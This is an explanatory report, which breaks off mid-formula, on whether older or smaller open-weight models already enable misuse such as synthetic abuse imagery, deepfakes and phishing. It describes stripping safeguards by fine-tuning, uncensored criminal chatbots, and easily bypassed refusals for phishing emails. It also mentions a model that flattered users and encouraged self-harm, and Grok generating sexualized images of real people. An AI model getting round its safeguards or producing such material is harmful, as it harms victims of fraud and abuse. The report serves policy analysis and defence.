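# Whether Hazardous Capabilities Already Exist in Older and Smaller Open AI Models

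## What it means for an older or smaller model to be enough

AI companies protect their models against harmful use with safeguards such as refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring and account bans. Someone who wants help with fraud, malware or a pathogen can try to break the newest model's safeguards, or can download a different model that never had safeguards or has had them removed. The downloaded model will usually be less capable than the newest one, but if it is capable enough for the task, the newest model's safeguards prevent very little.

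### Open weights

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and users reach the model only through a website or a programming interface. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. The term "open source" traditionally covers code and data too, which many "open" AI releases leave out (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025). The difference hardly matters for misuse, because the weights are enough to run and alter a model.

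The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, examined open-weight model releases in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report to the president. According to its *Background* chapter, once a developer releases a model's weights, users can customize the model with far less skill, money and computing power than training a new one would take. The developer can no longer see what they do with it. Users can also run the model on their own machines, which protects the privacy of a hospital's data but also a criminal's.

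How a user can remove a safeguard depends on where it is. Filters and monitors are separate programs around the model, so a user with a private copy can leave them out. Refusal training is in the weights, and fine-tuning, which means further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, can undo it. Many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to do this, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, but one skilled person can remove a model's safeguards and share the result with everyone else. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

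A developer also cannot take back a release. It can ask websites to stop offering the weights, but it cannot revoke the copies people already have, as Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

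Tamper-resistant safeguards are meant to change this. Ordinary refusal training leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model and trains the model to withhold it. A tamper-resistant method tries to keep the knowledge out, by filtering the training data, or to make it hard to restore. If such a method worked well enough, an open-weight model would count as defended even on the attacker's own computer. Casper and colleagues aim only to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous", because enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard.

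Defenses against hostile training have not been very hard to overcome so far. Developers often report that their defenses withstand thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples, but the best result other teams have confirmed is several hundred training steps. Each step usually uses several examples, so the gap is smaller than it looks. Filtering biology out of the training data has worked better, and some models built that way resist thousands of steps. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, though finding suitable training data could be a further obstacle. Filtering also did not stop a model with no knowledge of biological threats from answering questions about them when researchers gave it a text containing the answers.

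### The threshold and the window

Let T be the capability threshold for some misuse, the level of ability at which a model becomes materially useful for it. A defended model is one whose safeguards hold against the attacker in question. Those safeguards make a difference to the misuse only while

**ability of the defended model ≥ T > ability of the best undefended model**

When both models are below T, the safeguards have nothing useful to withhold. When both have reached it, the attacker takes the undefended one. The time in between is the window:

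**window = date an undefended model reaches T − date a defended model reached T**

Whether a model counts as defended depends on the attacker. A hosted model that refuses a novice may comply with a patient expert, and for that expert it is undefended. So the period when a capability is available only from defended models can end without any open release. Kapoor and colleagues warn against treating closed models as safe by default.

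This example of the formula uses invented dates and an invented ability scale from 0 to 100. A company releases defended models that score 40 in January 2024, 60 in January 2025 and 80 in January 2026. Open-weight models score 25 in June 2022, 45 in October 2024, 62 in October 2025 and 82 in November 2026.

| Misuse | T | Defended model reaches T | Undefended model reaches T | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
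| Writing scam letters | 20 | January 2024 | June 2022 | None |
| Finding flaws in neglected software | 55 | January 2025 | October 2025 | 9 months |
| Breaking into a well-kept network | 75 | January 2026 | November 2026 | 10 months |

For the scam letters, the subtraction gives minus 19 months. An undefended model reached the capability first, so the window is zero, and later safeguards cannot change that. In the summer of 2026, the safeguards on the company's best model affect only the network attack. The window can be zero even when the lag, the time by which open-weight models trail, is long. The lag is nine or ten months throughout this example, and a later section measures it for hacking.

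This reasoning resembles a model in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), which expresses an AI model's performance as p = f(i), where i is the money spent on computing power for training. As chips and algorithms improve, f rises, so the same money buys more performance and the same performance costs less. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A dangerous "Capability X" appears once p passes a threshold. The biggest spenders reach it first, then mid-sized companies, and eventually individuals.

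The basic version of that model assumes that everyone has to train their own system. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that open weights remove the wait, because one rich developer that publishes its weights gives everybody Capability X on the same day. The window therefore ends with the first undefended release above T, which may come years before an individual could afford the training.

For a fixed misuse, it doesn't matter that the biggest spenders keep moving ahead. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a writer on AI policy, distinguishes policies aimed at the moving frontier from those aimed at a fixed level of capability, which keeps getting cheaper. Toner calls the time before a capability spreads an "adaptation buffer" and wants governments to use it to build defenses. NTIA's *Recommendations* chapter uses the term "policymaking runway" for the time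 between when a capability appears in leading closed models and when it appears in open-weight ones. The runway starts whether or not the closed model's safeguards hold, so it can be longer than the corresponding window.

### Why T is not one number

Using a single T for each misuse is a simplification, because a more knowledgeable user can do the same task with a less capable model. Developers' thresholds reflect this by specifying both a user and an outcome. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches "High" in biology if it meaningfully helps a novice (someone with basic technical training) to create a known threat, and "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. Experts can also do more without a model, so a low T for them does not necessarily mean that the model helps them much.

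*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes how a developer can estimate the risk a model adds. The developer estimates how long it takes to cause a given harm without the model and how many novices would be willing to spend that long. It then repeats the estimate with the model available, including the time that safeguards add, and takes the difference in risk. This calculation need not produce a sharp threshold. More people find the effort worthwhile as the time required falls, and T marks the region where their number starts to matter.

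Whether a model is enough also depends on how much effort the attacker puts into improving its performance. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested how much an attacker could improve the performance of Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, without outside help. The model attempted 36 hacking puzzles from a competition for high school students. The attacker could allow more or longer attempts, or improve the instructions, the model itself or the scaffold, which is the software that gives a model tools and organizes its work. With eight hours on one data-center chip, the success rate rose by more than 40% relative to the starting point. The gain may be smaller against a defended company network, which is very different from a school puzzle. But a safety test that runs a model once, with its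 default scaffold, will underestimate how close an attacker could bring it to T.

Repeated attempts are the simplest part of this. If a model solves a task in c of n trial runs, the estimated chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

**pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)**

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. A model that succeeds in 3 of 12 runs has a 25% chance with one attempt and an 84% chance with five.

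Those extra attempts are useful only if failures have minor consequences. Wei and colleagues distinguish settings that an attacker can reset, such as a copy of a program on a private machine, from settings where failures have lasting effects, such as a login page that locks the account after several wrong guesses. If the attacker can reset, a model that usually fails may be good enough. If not, k is close to 1, and T is correspondingly higher. Much laboratory work is closer to the second kind of setting, since a failed attempt uses up materials and time.

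What people can get out of a published model can change even though its weights never do. A better scaffold can push an old model past T long after its release, so a window can close without any new model being released. Toner lists this among the ways the adaptation plan could fail, since new techniques might suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking.

### Older is not the same as smaller

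Older models matter because people already have copies of them. A smaller model is one that runs on cheap hardware, which lowers the cost of using it and makes that use less visible. Large models mostly run in commercial data centers, where NTIA suggests a takedown request is more likely to work. When someone runs a model on a laptop, no company is involved that could receive such a request.

A model's size often does not reflect its capability. Meta's Llama 3 8B is newer than its Llama 2 70B and has about a ninth of the parameters, yet it scores higher on a number of benchmarks. NTIA uses the pair to show how fast size limits become outdated. The 2023 US executive order defined the models of concern as those with at least tens of billions of parameters, which covers the weaker model but not the stronger one. Some hazardous models were small from the start. Many image and video generators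 have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and some biological design tools have a few hundred million. For general-purpose models, Toner estimates that a task that first requires a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later.

On any given date, the best undefended model may be the latest large open-weight release, running on rented servers. For a well-funded group, that is the model to compare with T. For a lone offender with a home computer, the comparison is with the best model that computer can run, so the window lasts longer.

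### Uplift compared with what?

Uplift is how much a tool improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task. Marginal uplift is the improvement beyond what the person could already get elsewhere. Suppose 5% of novices complete some task unaided, 20% with web search, 28% with last year's open-weight model and 30% with the newest closed model. The closed model's uplift is 25 percentage points over no assistance, 10 over web search and 2 over the older model. A developer, a critic and a regulator can each quote a different one of these figures and be correct, because each figure uses a different baseline.

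Much of the early argument about open models went wrong in this way, according to Kapoor and colleagues. They define marginal risk as the risk that open models add beyond closed models or existing technology, and they propose six steps for assessing it:

1. Name the threat: the misuse, how it would happen, who would do it and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm already occurs without open models.
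3. Establish what defenses already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given the answers so far.
5. Ask how easily new defenses could meet the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The paper checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. The gaps do not make those six studies wrong, but the studies are not enough on their own to show that open models increased the risk.

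In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers had used automated tools for years, defenders could use the new ones too, and the team knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. They stated that this judgment assumes defenders would keep better access to the best tools. For sexual images of real people made without their consent, they found a considerable marginal risk. Image-editing software had long made such pictures possible, but open models could be tuned to a specific person and let people with no skill make them. They wrote that even if future models had robust safeguards, "already-released models will continue to be misused."

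As its designers acknowledge, the framework does not weigh benefits against risks, so it is not enough on its own to decide whether to release a model. It also covers only threats that someone has already thought of, which they list as another limit.

NTIA built its 2024 report on the same idea but made the test stricter. It counted a risk as marginal only if the risk was greater for open-weight models than for closed ones, greater than the risk from other technology (including AI models too small for the official definition), and came from future releases, beyond that from open-weight models already in circulation. The last two conditions put smaller and older models into the baseline. Using this test, NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It added that the existence of one unsafe open model does not make it wise to release another.

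NTIA also noted that researchers mostly study models that are already out, so they may find proof that a release was dangerous only when nobody can reverse it. It proposed testing leading closed models to preview what open-weight models would be able to do next.

OpenAI's biology threshold for novices measures a model's help against a different baseline, the tools available in 2021. That baseline leaves out nearly every open-weight model now available, so a model can cross the threshold while adding little to what an attacker could download last year. A fixed date does guard against a baseline that rises with each release, an objection that applies to OpenAI's test of gpt-oss. But it cannot show whether a new model's safeguards keep anything out of an attacker's reach. That requires running older and smaller models on the same tasks, which most evaluations still don't do systematically, according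 to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

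## Stable Diffusion 1.5 and abusive imagery

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is an open-weight image generator released in October 2022. It has about a billion parameters and runs on a home computer, and several later open-weight models make better pictures. It and its close relatives gave offenders a practical way to make sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. The record of this misuse now covers four years, long enough to see what happens after a model without effective safeguards becomes capable enough for such misuse.

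*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) dates the change to 2022. Before then, people faked sexual pictures with photo editors, which took skill, or with early AI "undressing" programs, which gave uneven results. In April 2022 OpenAI released DALL-E 2, a closed model that could turn a sentence into a nearly photographic picture. OpenAI filtered explicit images out of the training data, checked prompts and outputs, and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers later got it to produce some explicit images, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it at scale to make sexual images of particular people.

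In August 2022 Stability AI released the first Stable Diffusion with open weights. It came with a license, a user agreement and a content filter that anyone with a copy could switch off. Going by the release dates, only a defended model could make such pictures for the four months before this release. The early abuse mostly targeted celebrities. In September 2022, researchers published a way to teach an open model a new face from a handful of photographs. Users could not train DALL-E 2 in that way, so there was arguably never a period when only a defended model could make such pictures of private individuals.

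### How the generator works

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which learns to make pictures by learning to remove noise from them. In training, a program mixes a captioned picture x₀ with random noise ε:

**x_t = a_t · x₀ + b_t · ε**

As the step number t rises, a_t shrinks and b_t grows, until almost nothing of the picture is left. The network receives the noisy picture, the step number and the caption, and is trained to predict the noise. After training on enough examples, it can start from pure noise and a new caption, subtract a little of the noise it predicts, and repeat until a picture appears. The result doesn't have to resemble any single training picture, because the network has learned how words relate to shapes, textures and objects and can combine them in new ways.

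The model fits on a home graphics card because it works on a compressed version of the picture. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels, with three color values each, consists of 786,432 numbers. Stable Diffusion compresses it to a grid of 64 by 64 with four values each, or 16,384 numbers, 48 times fewer. A separate part of the model expands the finished grid into a full picture. A billion parameters at two bytes each take up about two gigabytes, well within the memory of a gaming card. In early 2024 Pfefferkorn, a research scholar at the Stanford Internet Observatory, wrote that people easily made realistic explicit images on consumer hardware.

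### What the training data contained

Stability AI trained the 1.x models on data from LAION-5B, a public list of links to more than five billion captioned images from the web. Nobody had curated it closely, and it contained a good deal of pornography. It also contained images of child abuse, as David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory showed in an audit, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023). (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.)

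The audit relied largely on hashes, which are digital fingerprints of files. Child protection organizations keep lists of hashes of known abuse images, so researchers can look for matches without viewing the pictures. The audit found more than 3,000 suspected images, of which 1,008 were confirmed, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’* (2024). The true number is probably higher, because hash lists contain only images that someone has already reported. The team also checked only part of the dataset, according to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023). Stability AI replied that it had filtered the LAION data before training on it, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023).

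It is unclear how much these images contributed to what the model can do. The confirmed ones amount to about one in five million entries. Removing all of them would have left most of the problem in place, because a generator can combine what it learned from legal pornography with what it learned from ordinary pictures of children. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes abuse imagery, describes this mechanism in *Harm without limits* (2026). To prevent this, a developer has to filter out explicit images in general.

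LAION withdrew the dataset after the audit and reissued it in 2024 with thousands of links removed, too late to affect Stable Diffusion 1.5.

### A filtered successor that many users declined

Stability AI used a classifier to remove explicit images from the training data for its next model, Stable Diffusion 2.0, which came out in November 2022, a month after version 1.5. Many users complained and stayed with 1.5. In December the company released version 2.1, which was trained on less strictly filtered data.

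This is close to a natural experiment, though not a clean one. The two models were similar in release date, size and cost, and one was trained on far less explicit material. But version 2.0 also had a new text encoder, the part of the model that interprets the prompt, and many prompts that named artists or celebrities stopped working well. Users had also already built add-ons for the 1.x models that did not work with version 2.0. Some of those who stayed with the older models surely had no interest in pornography. Their reasons matter little for the question of misuse, though, because the filter made the new model less useful for explicit images, and anyone who wanted those images could keep the old one.

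Seven months later, *Generative ML and CSAM* (Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, 2023), a joint report by the Stanford Internet Observatory and the child protection nonprofit Thorn, traced realistic synthetic abuse imagery to open models. Hobbyists had been improving these models and related techniques to make convincing adult content, and offenders used both to make images of children. The researchers expected images indistinguishable from photographs to be common very soon.

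In August 2024 Runway, which had published Stable Diffusion 1.5, removed the model from its page on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, but copies stayed up under other accounts. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), whose data run to the end of 2024, reports over three million downloads of version 1.5 a month from Hugging Face, compared with 1.1 million for Flux, a much better open-weight generator released that August. Download counts include automated systems that fetch the same file repeatedly, and most of the use was presumably lawful. Still, the removal evidently did not make the model hard to get.

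### Add-ons for one person's likeness

A general model knows famous faces at best. To make it produce a particular person, users fine-tune it, and the usual method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves the model's own weights W frozen and trains a small correction:

**W′ = W + B·A**

If W is a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, it holds a million numbers. B can be 1,000 by 8 and A 8 by 1,000, for a total of 16,000 numbers, or 1.6% of the original. The correction therefore takes little computation to train and is small enough to send as an attachment. Training needs only a few dozen photographs and less than an hour on a consumer computer.

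Hawkins and colleagues measured how common such add-ons had become on Civitai, a site where users share image models. They found 34,439 models that their makers had tagged "Celebrity", with 14.9 million downloads since November 2022. Four fifths were LoRAs, and 97 of the hundred most downloaded models depicted women. The tag was not limited to celebrities, since one person depicted had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. In total, 2,804 accounts had uploaded such models, and one of them had uploaded 975.

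These numbers measure the supply of likeness models, not all of which are used to make sexual images. About 15% had the tag "sexy", and well under 1% had "nude" or "nsfw". Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to omit such tags. For ethical reasons, the team did not generate any images, so it inferred intent from names, tags and descriptions. It also could not count models that people share privately.

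The study also complicates the idea that the old model was enough. The team labeled 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux by hand and found that 7% of the Stable Diffusion variants targeted an identifiable person, compared with 29% of the Flux variants. In about four months, the Flux variants that targeted a person were downloaded 722,000 times on Civitai, nearly as often as their Stable Diffusion counterparts in the same sample had been in two years (759,000). So people who make these images do move to a better model when one is available. Flux is also open-weight, and abusers got its improvements in quality and ease of training along with everyone else.

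The researchers found no models for photorealistic depictions of minors on Civitai, and the site said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimized for child abuse material. But such models circulate elsewhere. In December 2025, analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation counted 202 models on one dark web forum, including likenesses of child actors and known abuse victims. The charity has found free add-ons that offenders trained on pictures of the abuse that a woman now in her twenties suffered as a small child.

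### What the Internet Watch Foundation has counted

IWF analysts assess material that the public reports and material they find by searching. They count an AI-generated image or video as criminal if it meets the definition in British law. Realistic items, which a viewer could not tell from a photograph, count the same way as photographs. The table below excludes drawings, cartoons and other non-photographic pictures, which the analysts put in a separate category.

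| Period | Realistic still images | Realistic videos |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 6,994 | 13 |
| 2025 | 4,586 | 3,443 |
| January to June 2026 | 6,310 | Not part of the announcement |

The figures for 2025 come from the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, and the video counts come from its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. The second page also gives a combined total of 15,036 items for the two years, and subtraction gives the number of stills in 2024. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports the count for 2026.

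There is no comparable number for 2023. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) reports that the IWF identified over 20,000 suspected AI-generated images that year, but the table counts confirmed images, so the two figures don't show a fall. By another IWF measure, AI-generated material rose by 380% from 2023 to 2024, according to heise online's *Watchdog*.

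The count of stills fell by a third in 2025 and then passed the previous year's total within six months. The Internet Watch Foundation says its totals depend on where its analysts look and what the public sends in, so these changes do not show that production fell and recovered. Its analysts also had the impression that offenders were turning from stills to video in 2025, though the charity does not record this. Most material that people make at home and exchange over encrypted connections never reaches the charity. The number of reports, which is less sensitive to a single large collection than the number of files, rose from 193 in 2024 to 491 in 2025.

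AI-generated stills made up about 1% of the 449,298 abuse images the IWF recorded in 2025. That share helps show the scale of the problem, but it is a poor measure of the harm to children when offenders use their faces or images of their past abuse.

Figures rose even faster in the United States, where the CyberTipline, the national hotline for child exploitation, received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. These reports cover grooming guides and undressing apps as well as images.

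### Open video generators

The jump from 13 videos to 3,443 came in the year when several capable open-weight video models appeared, following closed systems such as OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) says only that the new models may have contributed. Its analysts report that offenders adopted the open models immediately and, within a year, went from making short clips to making films with several characters, changing scenes and sound. The IWF's *IWF urges for loophole to be closed in proposed EU laws* (2025) reports 1,286 videos in the first half of 2025, which leaves more than 2,100 for the second half.

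Kamachee and colleagues studied which open models people use for sexual video in general. They took the ten model families with more than 10,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face in October 2025 and counted how often each appeared in searches of ordinary and sexual forums on Reddit, of Civitai, and of an archive of Civitai's models. Two families dominated, Wan 2.x from the Chinese company Alibaba and the older Stable Video Diffusion from Stability AI. On Civitai and the archive, Wan 2.x accounted for 62% of the sexual model listings and 41% of the other listings. In Reddit's sexual forums, Wan 2.x had 40% of the hits and Stable Video Diffusion had 46%.

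The method has weaknesses. Search hits accumulate over time, which favors older models, and the team had to assume that patterns in sexual content generally also hold for content made without consent. Wan 2.x was used for 94% of the sexual videos on Civitai, but also for 91% of the other videos, so its share mostly reflects its general popularity there. The data still support the conclusion that a few releases account for most of the activity. A handful of developers could therefore have made a difference by filtering their training data, as Stability AI did for Stable Diffusion 2.0. They needed to do this before the first capable release, because people could keep using the unfiltered model that preceded 2.0.

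### Undressing apps and Grok

Much of the abuse doesn't require downloading a model. "Nudify" apps turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, and some now return a video. The research company Graphika found that 34 providers of such images drew over 24 million visitors in September 2023. The users are often very young. In a Spanish case from that year, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims, and investigators identified 11 boys who had made or spread the pictures. In South Korea in 2024, fake sexual images circulated on Telegram across more than 200 schools, universities and the military, and over 80% of the people police arrested were teenagers.

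In January 2026 a similar scandal involved a large AI company's own product, xAI's chatbot Grok. Users of the social network X had Grok turn photographs of women and children into sexualized images. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* (2026) reports that EU policymakers were outraged. Apple threatened to remove Grok from its App Store, according to an NBC News report that *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites.

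Open weights matter even if hosted services can do this, because nudify apps depend on them. Kamachee and colleagues trace a supply chain from the developers of open models, to people who specialize those models for sexual content, to apps that give the specialized models a simple interface. Only the app's operator needs to have the capability, so a customer can use the app with just a photograph.

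Grok is a better objection because it is a closed model. Under the threshold condition, however, it was undefended, because its safeguards did not hold against ordinary users making ordinary requests. It also added little new capability, since people had been able to make such pictures at home for more than three years. It did make the process more convenient, on a network that already had the victims' photographs and the audience. Many of its users had presumably never considered installing an image generator.

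Committed offenders, by contrast, prefer open models because they can run them privately and without restrictions, even though these models are several months behind commercial services. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation have seen offenders warn each other against cloud services, including Grok's image generator, and some of their forums ban members who try to use one. They fear that a company will keep records that could identify them. Because this fear already keeps them away from hosted models, those models' refusals make little difference to this group.

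The window calculation therefore needs a qualification, because it covers whether a capable undefended model exists but not how many people will make the effort to use it. The window for still images closed in 2022 for a determined offender. Safeguards on hosted services still prevent harm, though, because it matters a great deal whether easily available apps will generate the image when the user is a teenager with a phone and a classmate's photograph.

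Report Remove is a British service that helps under-18s get sexual images of themselves taken down. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports of images that children believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). The figures include other kinds of image editing, so some of the fakes may not have involved AI.

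### What the law covers

Britain has gone furthest in extending the law to the tools as well as the images. It was already illegal there to make, possess or share AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, however realistic they are. In 2025 the government proposed also making it an offense to make, adapt, possess or supply an image generator for such material. Pandey reports that by October 2026 it was illegal to adapt or distribute a model for this purpose, and that developing one carried up to five years in prison. The government has also moved to ban nudification tools. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it an offense to create an intimate image of an adult without their consent.

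In March 2026, European Union institutions were still negotiating a revised directive on child sexual abuse. The proposal would have made it a crime to create, fine-tune, possess or distribute models designed for abuse imagery. The institutions have since reached a political agreement, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *IWF welcomes political agreement on recast of EU Directive*. AI-generated abuse imagery remains legal in some member states until they write the directive into national law. South Korea made it a crime in 2024 even to possess or view sexually explicit deepfakes.

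As of March 2026, no US federal law explicitly banned abuse image generators. Prosecutors can charge someone who produces abuse images under child abuse material laws if the images show a real child, and under obscenity laws if the images are wholly synthetic. One federal district court has held that the Constitution may protect private possession of synthetic images. The Take It Down Act of 2025, which covers adults as well as children, makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

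The British offense and the EU proposal apply to models that someone has made or adapted for abuse. Stable Diffusion 1.5, as Runway published it, is a general-purpose model, so having a copy is still legal, and an offense requires an abusive add-on or image. The British government plans to let bodies such as the IWF test whether future models can produce abuse imagery, but it does not require developers to run these tests before release.

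## Phishing, fraud and simple malware with small language models

Phishing means sending messages that trick people into clicking a harmful link, giving up a password or sending money. Criminals did this on a huge scale before language models existed, and it remains common. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) cites an industry count of 1,003,924 phishing attacks in the first quarter of 2025. A model is useful to a phisher if it writes better messages than the criminal would, or equally good ones for less money. That is not hard to do, and the first well-known chatbot for criminals reportedly used an open-weight model from 2021.

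### WormGPT

In the summer of 2023, a seller on the hacking site HackForums advertised WormGPT as a ChatGPT without restrictions, with licenses priced from €500 to €5,000. Krebs on Security (2023) interviewed Rafael Morais, the Portuguese programmer who ran the project. Morais claimed about 200 paying customers and said the service used GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. He would not discuss where its models came from, so the GPT-J claim depends on his word.

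The best-known test of WormGPT produced a single email. SlashNext, which sells email security, asked the chatbot to write an email pressuring an account manager to pay a fraudulent invoice, according to The Record's *By criminals, for criminals*. SlashNext's own analysts judged the result "remarkably persuasive".

Much of the rest was sales talk. The seller promised malware that nearly all antivirus programs would miss, but Morais told Krebs that the service now blocked requests about ransomware and financial crime. He also said the model had become "5 or 6 times better" without explaining how he measured this. His most believable remark, which hardly helped sales, was that WormGPT "has no difference from any other uncensored AI".

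The security company Trend Micro found that WormGPT was the only criminal offering of the time that looked like a real model trained on malicious data, while the others resembled scams or unfinished products. SecurityWeek (2024) reported that by May 2024, sellers were increasingly offering ways around the safeguards of mainstream chatbots instead of their own models. The WormGPT name remained in use as a brand. Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* describes a site with a similar name whose operators claim to have raised over $3 million from 147 investors, a figure that Trend Micro doubts.

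### Phishing emails tested on people

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested spear phishing, in which the sender tailors the message to its target, by sending emails to 101 people. The participants, recruited mostly through universities, had agreed to receive "targeted marketing emails" and did not know that the study was about phishing. The researchers assigned them at random to four groups and counted how many clicked a link.

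The control group received an ordinary scam email, and 12% clicked. A second group received an email that human experts had written to appeal to students and researchers in general, and 54% clicked. For a third group, software gathered public information about each person and a model wrote an individual email, and again 54% clicked. When a human could correct the software's work, the rate was 56%. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), reports the same rates.

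With about 25 people in each group, the 54% figures could each be off by some 20 percentage points. The AI emails clearly beat the control email, but the study is too small to show that they match expert work. The experts also wrote one email for everybody, while the model wrote a new one for each person. The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is closed. The team experimented with the open-weight Llama 3.1 but did not send its emails to participants.

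*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested small open-weight models on a much larger scale, with emails sent to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, running on a single data-center chip, generated the tailored emails.

| Email | Heiding and colleagues | Czybik and colleagues |
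|---|---|---|
| Generic, from a person | 12% | 4.1% |
| Generic, from a model | Not tested | 3.7% |
| Tailored, from a model | 54% | 10.0% |
| From a human expert | 54% (one email for all) | 24.2% (tailored) |

The two columns are not directly comparable because the university had trained its staff regularly and warned them that an exercise was coming, which probably reduced the number of clicks. The results also depend on who receives the emails. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports that AI-written emails deceived 11% of 108 older volunteers.

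Czybik and colleagues conclude that tailoring nearly tripled the click rate, but this probably overstates its effect. Most of the people who received generic emails had no public information online, and they clicked less often than others. The team also sent generic emails to 600 people who had such information. About 7% clicked on the version from GPT-4o, and about 5% on the human-written template. Tailoring raised the click rate by a factor of 1.5 to 2 over the rates in this group.

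The human expert, who had seven minutes per target and the same public sources, did far better than the small models. The models did worst on people with a lot of public information, only 6.3% of whom clicked. When given more text, the models tended to paraphrase and drift off the subject, so their emails contained fewer personal details. In a small side trial, ChatGPT produced better profiles of the targets, so a stronger model might come closer to the expert's results.

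The small models often produced badly structured emails, so the team fine-tuned them on fictional examples from GPT-4o, a closed model. An attacker would have to do this only once and could then run the fine-tuned model privately.

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) compared five models by having them write 17,916 emails based on public Instagram posts. Other AI models rated the emails and agreed with human annotators on 98% of the labels in a sample. They rated 96% of the emails from Gemma 7B, a small open-weight model, as persuasive, compared with almost 100% for GPT-4. The gap was wider for sender credibility, at 59% against 88%. Real spear-phishing emails scored 33% for persuasiveness and 15% for sender credibility. Larger models were not always more persuasive, as Llama 3.3, an open-weight model about ten times as large as Gemma, scored 78%.

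Seventy people then rated emails for suspiciousness on a five-point scale. The AI emails averaged 2.75, real phishing emails 4.44, and genuine business emails about 3. None of the raters was an email's intended recipient, so the study measures how plausible the emails looked, not whether they would have worked.

Refusals are a poor guide to which models can write phishing material. *GuardPhish* (2026) tested eight open-weight models offline with requests for such material. Llama 3.1 8B produced usable emails for 4% of the email requests, and Phi-3 14B for 89%. Llama's low rate mostly reflects refusals rather than inability, and an attacker can use Phi-3 instead.

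Closed models are not well defended against phishing requests either. Heiding and colleagues found the refusals easy to get around, because a good phishing email and a legitimate one may differ only in the sender's intention. A model that refused to write any email with a deadline and a link would be little use for office work. There was probably never a period when closed models' safeguards kept ordinary phishing text out of attackers' reach.

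### What the messages cost

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Suppose a criminal wants 100,000 messages of 500 tokens each, and a small model costs $0.11 per million tokens, an assumed price:

**100,000 × 500 = 50 million tokens**

**50 × $0.11 = $5.50**

The same cost calculation applies to political messages. Tailored emails cost more because a model has to process information about each target. Czybik and colleagues spent about $120 on 4,010 emails, or just under three cents each. At that rate, 100,000 emails would cost about $3,000.

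Delivery also costs money. Spam filters start to block a web domain after it has sent roughly 100 emails, and Heiding and colleagues estimate that a new domain costs about a dollar. Sending the 100,000 messages would therefore take 1,000 domains and cost about $1,000, about 180 times the price of the generic text.

They estimate the expected income from one email as

**r = p · q · m**

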